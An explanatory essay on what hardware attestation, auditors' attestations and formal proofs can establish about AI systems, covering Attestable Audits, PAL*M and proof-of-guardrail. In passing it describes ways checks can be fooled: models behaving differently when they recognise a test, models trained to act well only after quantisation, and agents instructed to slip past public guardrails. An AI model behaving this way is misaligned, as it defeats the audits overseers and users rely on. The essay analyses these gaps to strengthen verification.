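# Attestation and formal verification as grounds for trusting an AI system: what each can and cannot establish

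## What an attestation claims and what a proof claims

Attestation and formal verification give people grounds to trust a computer system that they cannot inspect. An attestation is a signed statement about what a system is, what it ran, or what an examiner found inside it. A formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets a written specification. Engineers developed both for ordinary hardware and software, and researchers now apply them to systems built on neural networks. Part of the demand comes from the law. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points to rules such as the European Union's AI Act, which set requirements for a model's accuracy, training procedure and data. A developer who keeps the model and the data confidential has to satisfy a regulator or a customer without disclosing either.

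### Remote attestation, step by step

Suppose a bank wants to send customer files to a language model that runs on a cloud company's machines, but does not want the company's staff to read them. The company can promise to run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor or virtual machine whose memory and code the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. The chip encrypts the TEE's memory and decrypts data only while the program inside is working on it. Bursell, who directs an industry consortium for this technology, points out in the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* that customers who ask for a TEE because they do not trust the operator have no reason to believe the operator's assurance that the program is in one. Remote attestation replaces that assurance with a signature from the chip.

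*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gave the parties their usual names. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as RFC 9334, an informational document and not a standard. The cloud machine is the Attester, which produces Evidence about itself. A Verifier appraises the Evidence and issues a result, which the bank, as the Relying Party, uses to decide what to do. An Endorser, typically the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the hardware's ability to produce genuine Evidence, and a Reference Value Provider supplies the values the Evidence should contain. One organisation can hold several of these roles, and a cautious bank might run its own Verifier.

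The Verifier begins the exchange by challenging the machine with a nonce, a fresh and unpredictable number that the machine must include in the Evidence before signing it. Without the nonce, an operator could record one good report from a genuine TEE and replay it from a machine that has none. A matching nonce shows that the machine signed the Evidence after the challenge was issued, but not when it collected the values it signed, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. The machine's state may also change a moment afterwards.

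The hardware then measures the software as it loads into the TEE by computing a cryptographic hash, a short string of fixed length that changes if any bit of the software changes. The hash covers only what the machine loaded at the start, and the machine may run more later. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, warns that a program can add memory pages after start-up and that the report will not reflect them. The usual remedy is a chain in which each piece of code, beginning with the measured code, checks the next before starting it, up to the application. For the virtual-machine TEEs that cloud companies rent out, ANSSI judged in October 2025 that no provider yet allowed customers to audit the whole chain.

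The hardware uses a key inside the chip to sign the measurement, the nonce, the processor model and the firmware version. The manufacturer has signed that key, so the Verifier can follow a chain of certificates from the report to the manufacturer's published root key and conclude that a genuine chip produced the report. This conclusion fails if someone extracts the key from the chip, which has happened.

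Finally, the Verifier compares the measurement with a reference value, because a hash is meaningless to anyone who does not already know which one to expect. The Verifier can compute the expected hash by building the software from source and hashing the result, or get it from somebody it trusts. RFC 9334 also permits looser comparisons, such as checking whether the measurement is on a list of approved values. If the check succeeds, the bank still has to know that it is talking to the TEE that produced the report, because an operator could attest with one program and use another for the conversation. The signed report can therefore contain a key for the encrypted connection, which ties the connection to that TEE.

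### Identity, behaviour and judgement

A successful run of this protocol identifies a program. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) points out that the remote party wants assurance about how a program behaves, but the protocol certifies only "what exact executable is running". An attested program may have bugs or be malicious. Anyone who believes that it behaves well is relying on the vendor's word, which the certificates bind to the vendor without testing it. Similarly, the seal and label on a medicine bottle show which product is inside and that nobody has opened it, but it takes a clinical trial to find out whether the medicine works. Birkholz and colleagues describe attested systems as being in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and they distinguish trust, which is a choice someone makes, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system that can inform the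 choice.

An attestation can convey more than a program's identity if the attested program does some checking of its own. Haldar and colleagues built a virtual machine that checked properties of the code running inside it, such as whether the code used only a restricted interface for input and output, and then attested to the result. The virtual machine itself still needed an ordinary signed hash. Chantasantitam and colleagues apply a similar approach to language models on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip. Their software, running inside the TEE, hashes an operation such as a fine-tuning run or chat session, together with its inputs and outputs, and includes the hashes in the signed report. A Verifier then compares them with values that a trusted authority associates with a particular property. The overhead was under 11 per cent for common operations. An evaluator could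 use the same technique to show that a given benchmark, run on given weights, produced a given score. This provides more evidence than a program hash alone, but only about the run that took place, not about how the model would behave on other inputs.

People also use the word "attestation" in a sense that has nothing to do with chips. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in a RAND security guide, opens with TEEs but then defines attestation as technical assurance about properties such as a model's performance, fairness, robustness and transparency, for use in annual reviews and regulatory filings. Its product list includes both AMD's encryption for virtual machines and a governance platform. Assessing fairness requires someone to choose a definition and tests and to judge whether the results are good enough, which a chip cannot do by hashing memory.

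Hardware attestation and auditor's attestation are better kept as separate terms. A hardware attestation is a statement, signed with a key held in a chip or cloud platform, that reports which software the machine loaded and, if that software records them, its inputs and outputs. An auditor's attestation is a signed judgement by an independent person or body, stating what they examined and what they concluded. The signature establishes who made the judgement, and its reliability depends on the auditor's competence, independence and access to the system. Two copies of the same program should give the same measurement, while two competent auditors may well disagree. Unlike a hash, though, an auditor's judgement can address the question the bank or regulator actually has.

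### Why reading the code is not enough

If the measurement of ordinary software matches a build from published source code, an expert can also read the source and form a view of what the program does. This option is mostly unavailable for a neural network.

A neural network is a mathematical function f that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into another, such as a score for each possible label. It applies a series of layers in sequence. Each layer multiplies its input x by a table of numbers W, adds a list of numbers b, and passes every result through a simple fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero, so the layer computes ReLU(Wx + b). Training sets the entries of W and b, which are called the weights. The source code specifies only this general structure, so the same code can run networks that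 do quite different things.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives two tiny networks that show the difficulty. Both take two numbers, x1 and x2, and have three internal units. The first uses only the weights 1, −1 and 0, and it computes ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2). A reader can work out by hand that the last two terms add up to x2, so the network returns the larger of the two numbers. The second has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), which are all close to the larger number, but it returns 0.07 for (−5, −3), where the larger number is −3.

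That network has nine multiplying weights, whereas a large language model has billions. A hash identifies a file of weights exactly but doesn't help predict what the network will do with the next input.

### The form of a proof

Testing the second network on more pairs would help, but only for the pairs tested. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, start from the observation that the space of possible inputs is effectively infinite. Even a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades for each, can take a number of forms that has 1,889 digits. Formal verification aims at statements about all the inputs in a set at once. They have the form

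for every x in D, P(f(x)).

Here f is the model, the mathematical object that the proof is about; D is the set of inputs it covers; and P is the specification, the precise written property that the output must have. (P can also refer to the input x, as in the next example.)

For Bollig's second network, let D be all pairs of numbers between 0 and 10, and let P be the property that the output lies within 1 of the larger number. P holds for every pair in D, and one can prove this by hand. Two straight lines divide the square of possible inputs into three regions, and the error is a linear function on each, so it is enough to check the corners of these regions. The largest error is 0.853, at the pair (10, 0). If D also includes negative numbers, P no longer holds throughout D, since the output for (−5, −3) is off by 3.07. It also fails on the original square if P requires an error below 0.5.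 A report that this network "has been verified" therefore leaves out most of the information if it doesn't give D and P.

The most common specification in the research literature is local robustness. Liu and colleagues define D as all inputs within a small distance ε of a given input, such as a photograph, and P as the condition that the score for the desired label stays above the score for every other label. A proof then shows that no change smaller than ε will flip the classification of that photograph, but it doesn't cover photographs outside that distance.

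Robustness is a popular property to prove, partly because it can be defined mathematically. Bollig asks what it would mean for a classifier of animal pictures to be correct. It should label dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but proving that it does requires a mathematical definition of which arrays of pixels show a dog, and with such a definition there would be little need for the network. So people prove properties that they can formalise and that seem related to correctness. The relation can be loose, since a network that labels every picture "cat" is robust because its classification never changes, yet it mislabels every dog.

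Programs carry out proofs about networks of useful size. Such a program is called a verifier, but it is unrelated to the verifier that checks attestation reports. Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the program reports that it holds. They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation where there is none. Many tools are incomplete because this makes them faster. Such a tool computes a region that contains every output the network can produce on D, but may also contain outputs it cannot produce. If the whole region satisfies P, the property is proved. If part of the region violates P, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce an output in that part. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts a false counterexample as a failure of soundness, whereas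 Liu and colleagues count it as a failure of completeness. Under both definitions, a sound verifier never certifies a false property of the function it analysed, which is what matters to someone relying on a certificate. However, that function is f, often with exact arithmetic, while the deployed network runs on hardware that rounds.

### Four questions to ask of any certificate

Readers can easily conclude more from a hardware attestation, an auditor's attestation or a proof than it establishes. It helps to ask what exactly is claimed, which object the claim is about, whose word or which assumptions it rests on, and what else one would need to conclude that the AI system will behave safely.

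The claim is usually narrower than its headline. A report from the system of Chantasantitam and colleagues might support the headline "attested fine-tuning", but the actual claim is that a particular operation on inputs with certain hashes produced outputs with certain hashes. A claim may be about a file of weights, the function those weights define, a program, or a whole service with its filters, tools and human staff. Applying evidence about one of these to another requires a further argument. For instance, a hash of the weights does not establish which instructions the operator puts before each user's question.

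The assumptions behind a claim are harder to find than the claim itself. Chantasantitam and colleagues trust the Intel processor and its TEE firmware to work as described, trust the NVIDIA hardware, and exclude physical attacks and side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces). They also used the Tamarin Prover, a tool for analysing security protocols, to prove that their protocol is secure. That proof also assumes the hardware can be trusted, so it gives no further reason to trust it. A proof about a neural network doesn't require trusting a manufacturer's claims, but it does require a verifier program without serious bugs and a running system that matches f.

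After a hardware attestation, one still needs evidence that the identified program behaves well. After an audit, one needs reasons to think the findings hold in situations the auditor did not examine. After a proof, one needs an argument that P captures what safety requires and that the inputs in use will fall within D. For Bollig's second network, somebody would have to make sure that only numbers between 0 and 10 reach it, perhaps by adding a check to the surrounding program.

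## A safety benchmark with an attested result: Attestable Audits

Much of the evidence about how language models behave comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. An outside auditor can't easily run one on a confidential model, because the developer doesn't want to hand over the weights, and if the auditor hands over the prompts instead, the developer can train the model on them or misreport the score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) proposes that the developer and auditor send the weights and prompts, encrypted, to a TEE that runs the benchmark and attests to what it ran. The design also passes the result on to individual users of the model, which makes it a good test of how far a hardware attestation can support a claim about behaviour.

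### From the developer's weights to the user's answer

The process can begin with a preparation step for models too large for the TEE's memory. The TEE starts from a published software image, generates a fresh pair of encryption keys, and produces an attestation that covers the image and the public key. The developer checks this attestation and encrypts the model so that only that TEE can decrypt it. The software inside then quantises the model, which means rounding each weight to fewer bits, and hashes both the full and the quantised weights. The hardware signs the two hashes together. The signature is evidence that a known program produced those quantised weights from those full weights.

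For the audit, a new TEE starts in the same way. The developer uploads the quantised model, and the auditor uploads a test program and its prompts. Each encrypts their upload with the TEE's key, so neither sees the other's material. The test program runs in a sandbox so that malicious code cannot tamper with the hashes, and it returns a single aggregate score.

Schnabl and colleagues describe the attestation as binding the hashes of the model, test program and prompts to the score. But in their pseudocode, the signed data contain only the hashes, and the TEE publishes the score next to them. A literal implementation would therefore not attest the score, and whoever passed it on could change 2.4 per cent to 0.4 per cent without invalidating the signature. The pseudocode is simplified, and the fix is simple: add the score to the signed data.

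When someone later uses the model, another TEE downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own opening attestation. The developer loads the model, and the TEE shuts down if the model's hash does not match the one on record. The user sends an encrypted prompt, the model answers, and the hardware signs the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score together. The user can check that the answer came from the audited model and that nobody altered it on the way. If the answer is harmful, the user has signed evidence to show a regulator that the audit missed something.

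A public transparency log holds the attestations, the software image, and the scripts that build the image. Anyone can rebuild the image and compute the reference value themselves. Every customer and regulator sees the same log, so a developer cannot show different audits to different customers.

A log does not include unpublished runs, though, so a developer might repeat a benchmark and publish only the best score. Scores vary somewhat between runs because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The design gives some protection against this. Every TEE has new keys, so the auditor has to upload the benchmark again for each run and would notice the retries, but outsiders depend on the auditor to report them.

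### The prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE for rented cloud machines, where the model had to run on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip (GPU). They quantised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, to 4 bits per weight and sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. In XSum, the model writes short summaries, which the test program compares with reference summaries. ToxicChat uses prompts from real conversations between users and chatbots, and a small classifier network labels each of the model's answers as toxic or not.

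For comparison, Attestable Audits reports results for the same quantised model without a TEE, on a machine with the same number of processor cores and on one with the same hourly price. It also reports results for the unquantised model, with 16 bits per weight, on an NVIDIA L40S GPU. Speeds and costs are per token. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

| | TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | GPU, no TEE |
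|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers (ToxicChat) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Attestable Audits puts the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but its figures imply about 48 times ($5.80 against $0.12). The 21.7 ratio is for an ordinary processor outside a TEE, which costs $2.61. Using the TEE multiplies that cost by a further 2.2. Doing without a GPU therefore raises the cost by a much larger factor than attestation and encryption do.

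The audit is slow but cheap in absolute terms. If all 500 ToxicChat answers ran to the limit of 256 tokens, generating them in the TEE would take about 19 hours and cost roughly $7. Generating them on the GPU would take about 11 minutes and cost about 15 cents.

### How much 500 prompts can show

In the TEE, the classifier marked 12 of the 500 ToxicChat answers as toxic, or 2.4 per cent. Another 500 prompts of the same kind would give a different count, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's underlying rate runs from about 1.4 to 4.1 per cent. The three runs of the quantised model gave 2.4, 2.0 and 1.7 per cent, differences that Schnabl and colleagues attribute to random sampling of the output. This variation leaves room for picking a favourable run.

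A perfect score would also leave uncertainty about how often the model gives toxic answers. A model that gives a toxic answer to 0.6 per cent of such prompts has about a one in twenty chance of getting through 500 of them without a failure, because 0.994 to the power of 500 is roughly 0.05. Zero failures in 500 therefore rule out only rates above about 0.6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a service that answers a million prompts a day would give 6,000 toxic answers.

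Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 prompts without a failure. With 256-token answers, the prototype would take about 16 months to run these, and the GPU a little over four days. The TEE's low speed therefore limits what an attested audit can establish about rare failures.

These numbers hold only for prompts drawn in the same way as the test's. In ToxicChat, 1.78 per cent of the prompts are jailbreak attempts, meaning prompts written to get around a model's safety training, so a sample of 500 would contain about nine. The score is almost no evidence of how the model would respond to a user who tries one jailbreak after another, especially since such a user is searching for a prompt that works rather than sampling at random. A model may also behave differently when it can recognise a test, which is a problem for human auditors as well.

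The attestation authenticates the score but doesn't establish whether the benchmark is valid. A small classifier assigns the "toxic" label, and its mistakes affect the signed score. Since the test program is confidential, an outside reader can't rule out that it ignores the model and always returns a perfect score, which the hardware would also sign. Under the design, the auditor and the regulator agree on the program and the prompts beforehand, so a user who relies on the score relies on their judgement of what it measures.

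### The audited model and the deployed one

The preparation step lets a developer audit the quantised model and then deploy the full one. Schnabl and colleagues argue that the developer can use the signed pair of hashes to convince others that the audit is "a valid approximation". The hashes establish that the audited model is a rounded copy of the deployed one, but whether the two behave alike has to be tested separately.

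The user's attestation combines the hash of the full model with the quantised copy's score. This mismatch is easy to overlook because a user would have to follow the chain back through the log to see it.

There is some evidence that quantisation changes little. In a separate test outside the TEE, the classifier flagged 10 of 500 answers as toxic at 2 bits per weight, 12 at 4 bits and 11 at 8 bits. On MMLU, counting only answers that the test program could read, the 4-bit model scored 56.2 per cent and the 8-bit model 57.5. But 500 prompts are too few to rule out a real difference in toxicity. If the runs are treated as independent samples, the rates of 2.4 per cent for the 4-bit model in the TEE and 2.6 per cent for the 16-bit model on the GPU are compatible with a true difference of about two percentage points in either direction, nearly as large as the rates themselves. The runs used the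 same benchmark, so comparing them prompt by prompt could narrow this range and show whether the two models fail on the same prompts.

The two copies differ more clearly in ability. The full model scored 58.9 per cent on MMLU and the copy in the TEE scored 51.4, although the full model, which ran on a GPU, also had a different context size (the amount of text the model can take in at once). A weaker copy may be a reasonable stand-in when the audit measures toxic answers. But if the audit were meant to show that a model is *unable* to do something dangerous, testing the weaker copy would bias the result in the developer's favour. A dishonest developer could also try to train a model that behaves well after rounding but badly before it, and every hash in the chain would still match.

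### Training, fine-tuning and evaluation on a GPU

A TEE that includes a GPU removes the need to quantise a model of this size. PAL\*M, by Chantasantitam and colleagues, ran Llama-3.1-8B unquantised in such a TEE. Its processor component uses TDX, Intel's technology for running whole virtual machines as TEEs. PAL\*M extends the work of Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, whose *LAMINATOR* (2024) used an older kind of Intel TEE to attest developers' claims about smaller models and their data.

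In PAL\*M's report on an evaluation, the signed hashes cover the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the test set and the score. In the pseudocode for Attestable Audits, the signature does not cover the score. PAL\*M's report also includes the GPU's attestation. PAL\*M can attest training, fine-tuning and quantisation in the same way, and a verifier can link these reports by their hashes. One report might show that a model was fine-tuned on a certain dataset, a second that the same model received a certain score, and a third that it produced a certain answer.

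Training data caused a technical problem. A large dataset stays on disk, outside the TEE's protected memory, and the training program reads records from it in random order. If the program hashed the dataset beforehand, whoever controls the machine could swap records between the hashing and the training. If it hashed records in the order in which it read them, every run would produce a different value. PAL\*M instead hashes each record d, together with its position in the dataset, at the moment of reading, and multiplies the results:

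H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n).

The multiplication is modulo a large prime number. The order of the factors doesn't affect the product, so H is the same for every random order, but it changes if someone replaces, repeats or omits a record. The method works only for operations that read every record exactly once, and it takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record.

The detailed results slightly exceed the 11 per cent limit that Chantasantitam and colleagues give for common operations, with 11.24 per cent for evaluating Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU with the data on disk and 11.39 per cent for a chat session of 50 questions. These figures are also shares of the total running time. The MMLU evaluation took 8.78 minutes with PAL\*M and 7.80 without it, an increase of 12.6 per cent. Fine-tuning the same model took only 1.4 per cent longer. A single attested prompt took 43.3 seconds instead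 of 14.5, because hashing, mostly of the 15 gigabytes of weights, took about 27 seconds. The baseline in each case was a machine already running as a TEE, so these figures exclude the overhead of confidential computing itself.

### What the Tamarin proof covers

Chantasantitam and colleagues used the Tamarin Prover to prove properties of a symbolic model of PAL\*M's protocol. They represent messages as symbols and assume that the cryptography is perfect, so nobody can forge a signature without the key or reverse a hash. A set of rules describes what each party can do. The adversary controls the network, the disk and the software that manages the virtual machines, and can read, replace or replay anything that passes through them. Tamarin searches for a sequence of steps that violates a stated property, or proves that there is none.

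In terms of the general form of a proof, f is this set of rules, D contains every sequence of steps the rules allow, and P is a list of security properties. The main ones are that the secret keys never leak, and that a verifier accepts a report only if

- the software image named in the report was the one installed in the TEE,
- the processor's signing component produced the report after checking that nobody had altered its contents,
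- the inputs named in the report entered the TEE's protected memory, and
- the output is the result of running the named operation on those inputs.

Tamarin proved these properties for four variants of the protocol, with the dataset in memory or on disk and with public or secret outputs. Each variant took less than 90 seconds. The proofs assume one step about the multiset of data records, which the researchers justified with a proof by hand.

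The last property in the list is weaker than the guarantee an auditor wants. The model represents the operation by an abstract symbol, runOp(op, I), so the proof establishes only that the output came from running the operation, whatever it is. An evaluation script that counts every answer as correct satisfies the property as well as a good script does. The proof also doesn't cover the Python code that implements PAL\*M, and it treats the GPU and the processor as a single trusted unit whose secure connection is already in place. An auditor still needs reference values to check that the installed image is the right one. Within these assumptions, the proof does rule out flaws in the exchange of messages, such as a way to replay an old report or attach a score to the wrong model. This is useful because protocol designers easily make such mistakes.

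### What a confidential GPU costs

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version of their system with suitable GPUs might reduce the overhead to about a factor of five. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found much lower overhead on a single H100, where confidential mode reduced throughput by 17.7 per cent for Mistral-7B and by 21.1 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

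*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared runs on the same host, disks and GPUs, changing only whether confidential mode was on. On these newer chips, confidential mode added an overhead of about 1 to 3 per cent for well-configured inference and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. The paper traced much of the larger overhead to the encrypted channel through which the processor sends commands to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds per command. In one widely used serving program, generating the next token for a batch of users took about 185 commands, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step of 4.51 milliseconds. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Processors also lost time waiting for each encrypted result before starting the next step, but software patches nearly eliminated that delay on a single GPU.

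Overhead is harder to keep low when GPUs exchange data, because the chips have to encrypt all of it. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5 per cent of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3 per cent on eight, while training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13 per cent. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, did not measure how long attestation and start-up take. They also took the security of the hardware as given, although an attestation is worthless if someone can forge its signature.

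With this overhead, the 300,000-prompt audit takes days for a model of this size, and the full-precision weights fit in memory. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports the first case in which outside benchmark developers evaluated a frontier-class proprietary model under cryptographic guarantees, and it describes computing overhead as no longer the main bottleneck. The next step it describes is spreading the evaluation over many confidential machines, which models with trillions of weights will require. However, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers ordinary customers inference inside a TEE through its API, although both companies sell confidential machines.

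### Why attested services promise privacy

Companies that offer attested inference use it mainly to support privacy claims. The best-known example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced as a "new frontier for AI privacy in the cloud" and not as a way to certify what a model does. Schnabl and colleagues compare their published software images with Apple's, which outsiders can also inspect.

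Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is a design paper for services of this kind. The design aims to keep users' prompts and answers, the developer's weights, or both, out of reach of the cloud company. Each party uses attestation to check that the expected code is running before releasing its secrets. The paper also recommends letting users audit where their data go within the system, to confirm that nothing stores or copies the data unnecessarily. It makes no claim about how the model will answer.

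According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the documentation for a commercial service, the service's attestation establishes that the hardware is genuine, that its configuration is secure, and that it is running the expected code. The company adds that this code "still has to be trustworthy". Its remedy is to publish the source code and make the build reproducible.

This remedy suits privacy because the code largely determines whether a prompt gets stored or leaves the machine in readable form. The weights hardly matter for privacy in a simple chat service, where the model only turns the prompt into an answer and the service encrypts that answer for the user. They matter more when the model can send emails or browse the web, because it can then pass data on by itself. But whether an answer is harmful depends on the weights, so even an expert can't determine that by reading all the published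 code.

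## An attested safety filter on an AI agent

A developer who can't show from a model's weights that it will behave well can add a guardrail, a separate program or second model that examines the AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks some of them. If the guardrail's code is public, anyone can inspect and test it, but the user of an online service can't see whether the developer is running it.

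*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses hardware attestation to address false claims by developers about their agents' safety checks. Sahara AI's project page of the same name gives the example of a fictional investment chatbot that advertises "fact-checked responses", although its developer has switched off the fact-checker and told the bot to recommend the developer's own shares. Under the proposed system, each answer would come with a signed statement that a particular public guardrail ran when the agent produced it. Unlike Attestable Audits, proof-of-guardrail does not identify the agent. The developer can therefore change the agent without a new audit, but the evidence of safety has to come entirely from the guardrail.

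### A public wrapper around a private agent

The TEE measures a wrapper program, f, which contains the guardrail, its settings, and the code that passes the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through the guardrail. The developer loads the private agent as a secret input only after the measurement, so the measurement covers the guardrail but not the agent.

For each message x that a user sends, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains a response r. It then computes the hash d = Hash(x, r) and requests a new attestation that contains d and the measurement of f.

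Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many software tools and chat with people on its owner's behalf. They ran it in Nitro Enclaves, the Amazon TEE that the Attestable Audits prototype also used. Inside the TEE, OpenClaw can use only one language model server, which is part of the wrapper. This server forwards requests to a model elsewhere and applies the guardrail to what passes through. The guardrail therefore checks every answer the agent gets from the model, provided that the agent can't tamper with the server or bypass it.

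### What the user checks

The user's software makes three checks, which take about 5 milliseconds and need no contact with the developer.

The verifier follows the signature's certificates back to Amazon's root key, which rules out a document that the developer forged or edited. It compares the measurement with the expected value for the public wrapper, which rules out a wrapper whose guardrail the developer removed or weakened. It also hashes the message and response and compares the result with d, which rules out an answer changed after the attestation or an attestation from a different exchange.

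According to Sahara AI, the user can compute the expected value from a software image that the developer has released, instead of rebuilding the wrapper. A user who does this must trust the developer's claim that the image matches the source code.

In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, the signed hash covered the response but not the question. A user asked whether to put all of their $20,000 savings into a newly launched token, and the bot advised against it and attested its answer. That answer repeats the sum, so it would be hard to present as a reply to a different question. A dishonest developer could more easily do this with an answer such as "Yes, that is safe", and the hash would still match. Including the question in the hash prevents this.

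### Tests, delay and cost

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should if the implementation makes the comparisons correctly. They did not test attacks in which the developer leaves the wrapper intact and gets a harmful answer past it, but they discuss such attacks as a limitation.

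The researchers tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, classifies messages as safe or unsafe. They ran it on examples from ToxicChat. Loki extracts the factual claims from an answer and searches the web for evidence on each. They ran it on FacTool-KBQA, a set of knowledge questions.

| Average time | With proof-of-guardrail | Without a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
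| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 29.7% |
| Response to ToxicChat example | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 27.8% |
| Response to FacTool-KBQA question | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 24.8% |

The increases come from encryption and the extra programs that relay network traffic in and out of the TEE. Producing an attestation adds about 0.1 seconds. Individual times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.7 seconds for the ToxicChat responses in the TEE, so the percentages are rough. The choice of guardrail affects the wait for an answer more than the TEE does, since fact-checking takes 16 seconds even on an ordinary machine.

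The machine with the TEE cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary machine that can run OpenClaw ($0.0104). The TEE has to hold the whole operating system and all the guardrail's software in memory, which requires a larger machine. Over a 30-day month, before any fees for the language models, the two machines cost about $138 and $7.50, a small difference for most businesses.

### What the filter lets through

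Llama Guard 3 flagged 54 per cent of the unsafe ToxicChat examples (a recall of 0.54). At that rate, about 460 of every 1,000 unsafe messages would pass. Each would come with a valid attestation, because the guardrail did run on it. The signed data contain no score or verdict that would help a user tell these messages from harmless ones.

The guardrail still reduces risk. Llama Guard 3 missed 46 per cent of the unsafe examples and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the safe ones. If these rates carried over to an agent that produces one unsafe message in every 100, then out of 10,000 messages the filter would pass 46 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 8,800 of the 9,900 safe ones. About 0.5 per cent of the messages that reach users would be unsafe, instead of 1 per cent without the filter. In that case, a valid attestation shows that the message went through a filter that roughly halves the risk.

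Loki had a higher detection rate but raised more false alarms, missing 19 per cent of the non-factual examples and flagging 39 per cent of the factual ones. Better guardrails may exist, but *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), which applies formal verification to guardrail classifiers, reports that every classifier it tested had provable "safety holes" that could let harmful content through.

These error rates also come from test examples that nobody chose to defeat this particular guardrail. A guardrail usually protects a service against its users, but here the adversary may be the developer, who can read the public guardrail, look for weaknesses, and write the agent's private instructions to exploit them. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents valid proofs while misleading its users. They warn that proof-of-guardrail "should not yet be interpreted or advertised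 as proof of safety".

A secret guardrail would be harder for the developer to study, but users could not rebuild it to obtain the expected measurement or judge what it does. An auditor could inspect it in confidence and publish the measurement, but users would then have to rely on the auditor. Jin and colleagues wanted to avoid this because no single auditor has everyone's trust across different platforms.

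### Which weights answered

In the experiments, both language models ran outside the TEE. The agent used GPT-5.1, and the wrapper reached Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers. The measured part of this guardrail is therefore code that sends a message to an outside service and acts on the reply. The attestation shows that the code made the call, but not which weights produced the reply.

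Jin and colleagues note that the wrapper can encrypt the connection and check the server's certificate to confirm it has reached the genuine service. These steps don't show what the service runs. According to *NanoZK* (2026), a provider could cheat by swapping in a cheaper model, rounding the weights aggressively or returning stored answers, and only contracts deter this at present. If a provider replaced Llama Guard 3 with a weaker classifier, more than 460 of the 1,000 unsafe messages might pass, and every attestation would still be valid. Jin and colleagues leave the user to decide whether to trust the outside services.

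A forwarding service adds another party to trust. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, explain that such a service decrypts each request and encrypts it again for the provider, so it can read and alter everything in between. That would include a guardrail's verdict. They built a forwarding service whose operator can do neither, because the code that handles the messages runs in a TEE and the customer's software verifies it before sending anything. This added about 6 milliseconds of delay per request. However, the design assumes that the model provider is honest, so it doesn't establish which weights produced the response either.

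Running the models inside the TEE addresses this. For *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built a test environment in which regulators can monitor AI agents. One model plans the agent's actions, another carries them out, and a third judges whether they comply with privacy law. All three run in TEEs on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, and the attestation evidence includes hashes of their weights. The attestations add less than 1 per cent to the running time.

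But even when the judging model has the right weights, Duddu and colleagues can only measure its accuracy, as with Llama Guard 3. KNOX also limits which operating-system functions the agent may use, and sets new limits for each prompt. The processor's signed report covers the software's state at launch, so it does not by itself show that the limits were in force. The researchers leave this to future work.

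A developer could run Llama Guard 3 in the same way, since its weights are public. GPT-5.1's weights are private, so only OpenAI, or a company it gave the weights to, could attest that GPT-5.1 had answered.

### How far the proposed remedies go

Jin and colleagues recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails and wrappers that the community considers best practice, based on research, shared benchmarks and attempts to break them. Most users would trust this judgement rather than evaluate a guardrail themselves.

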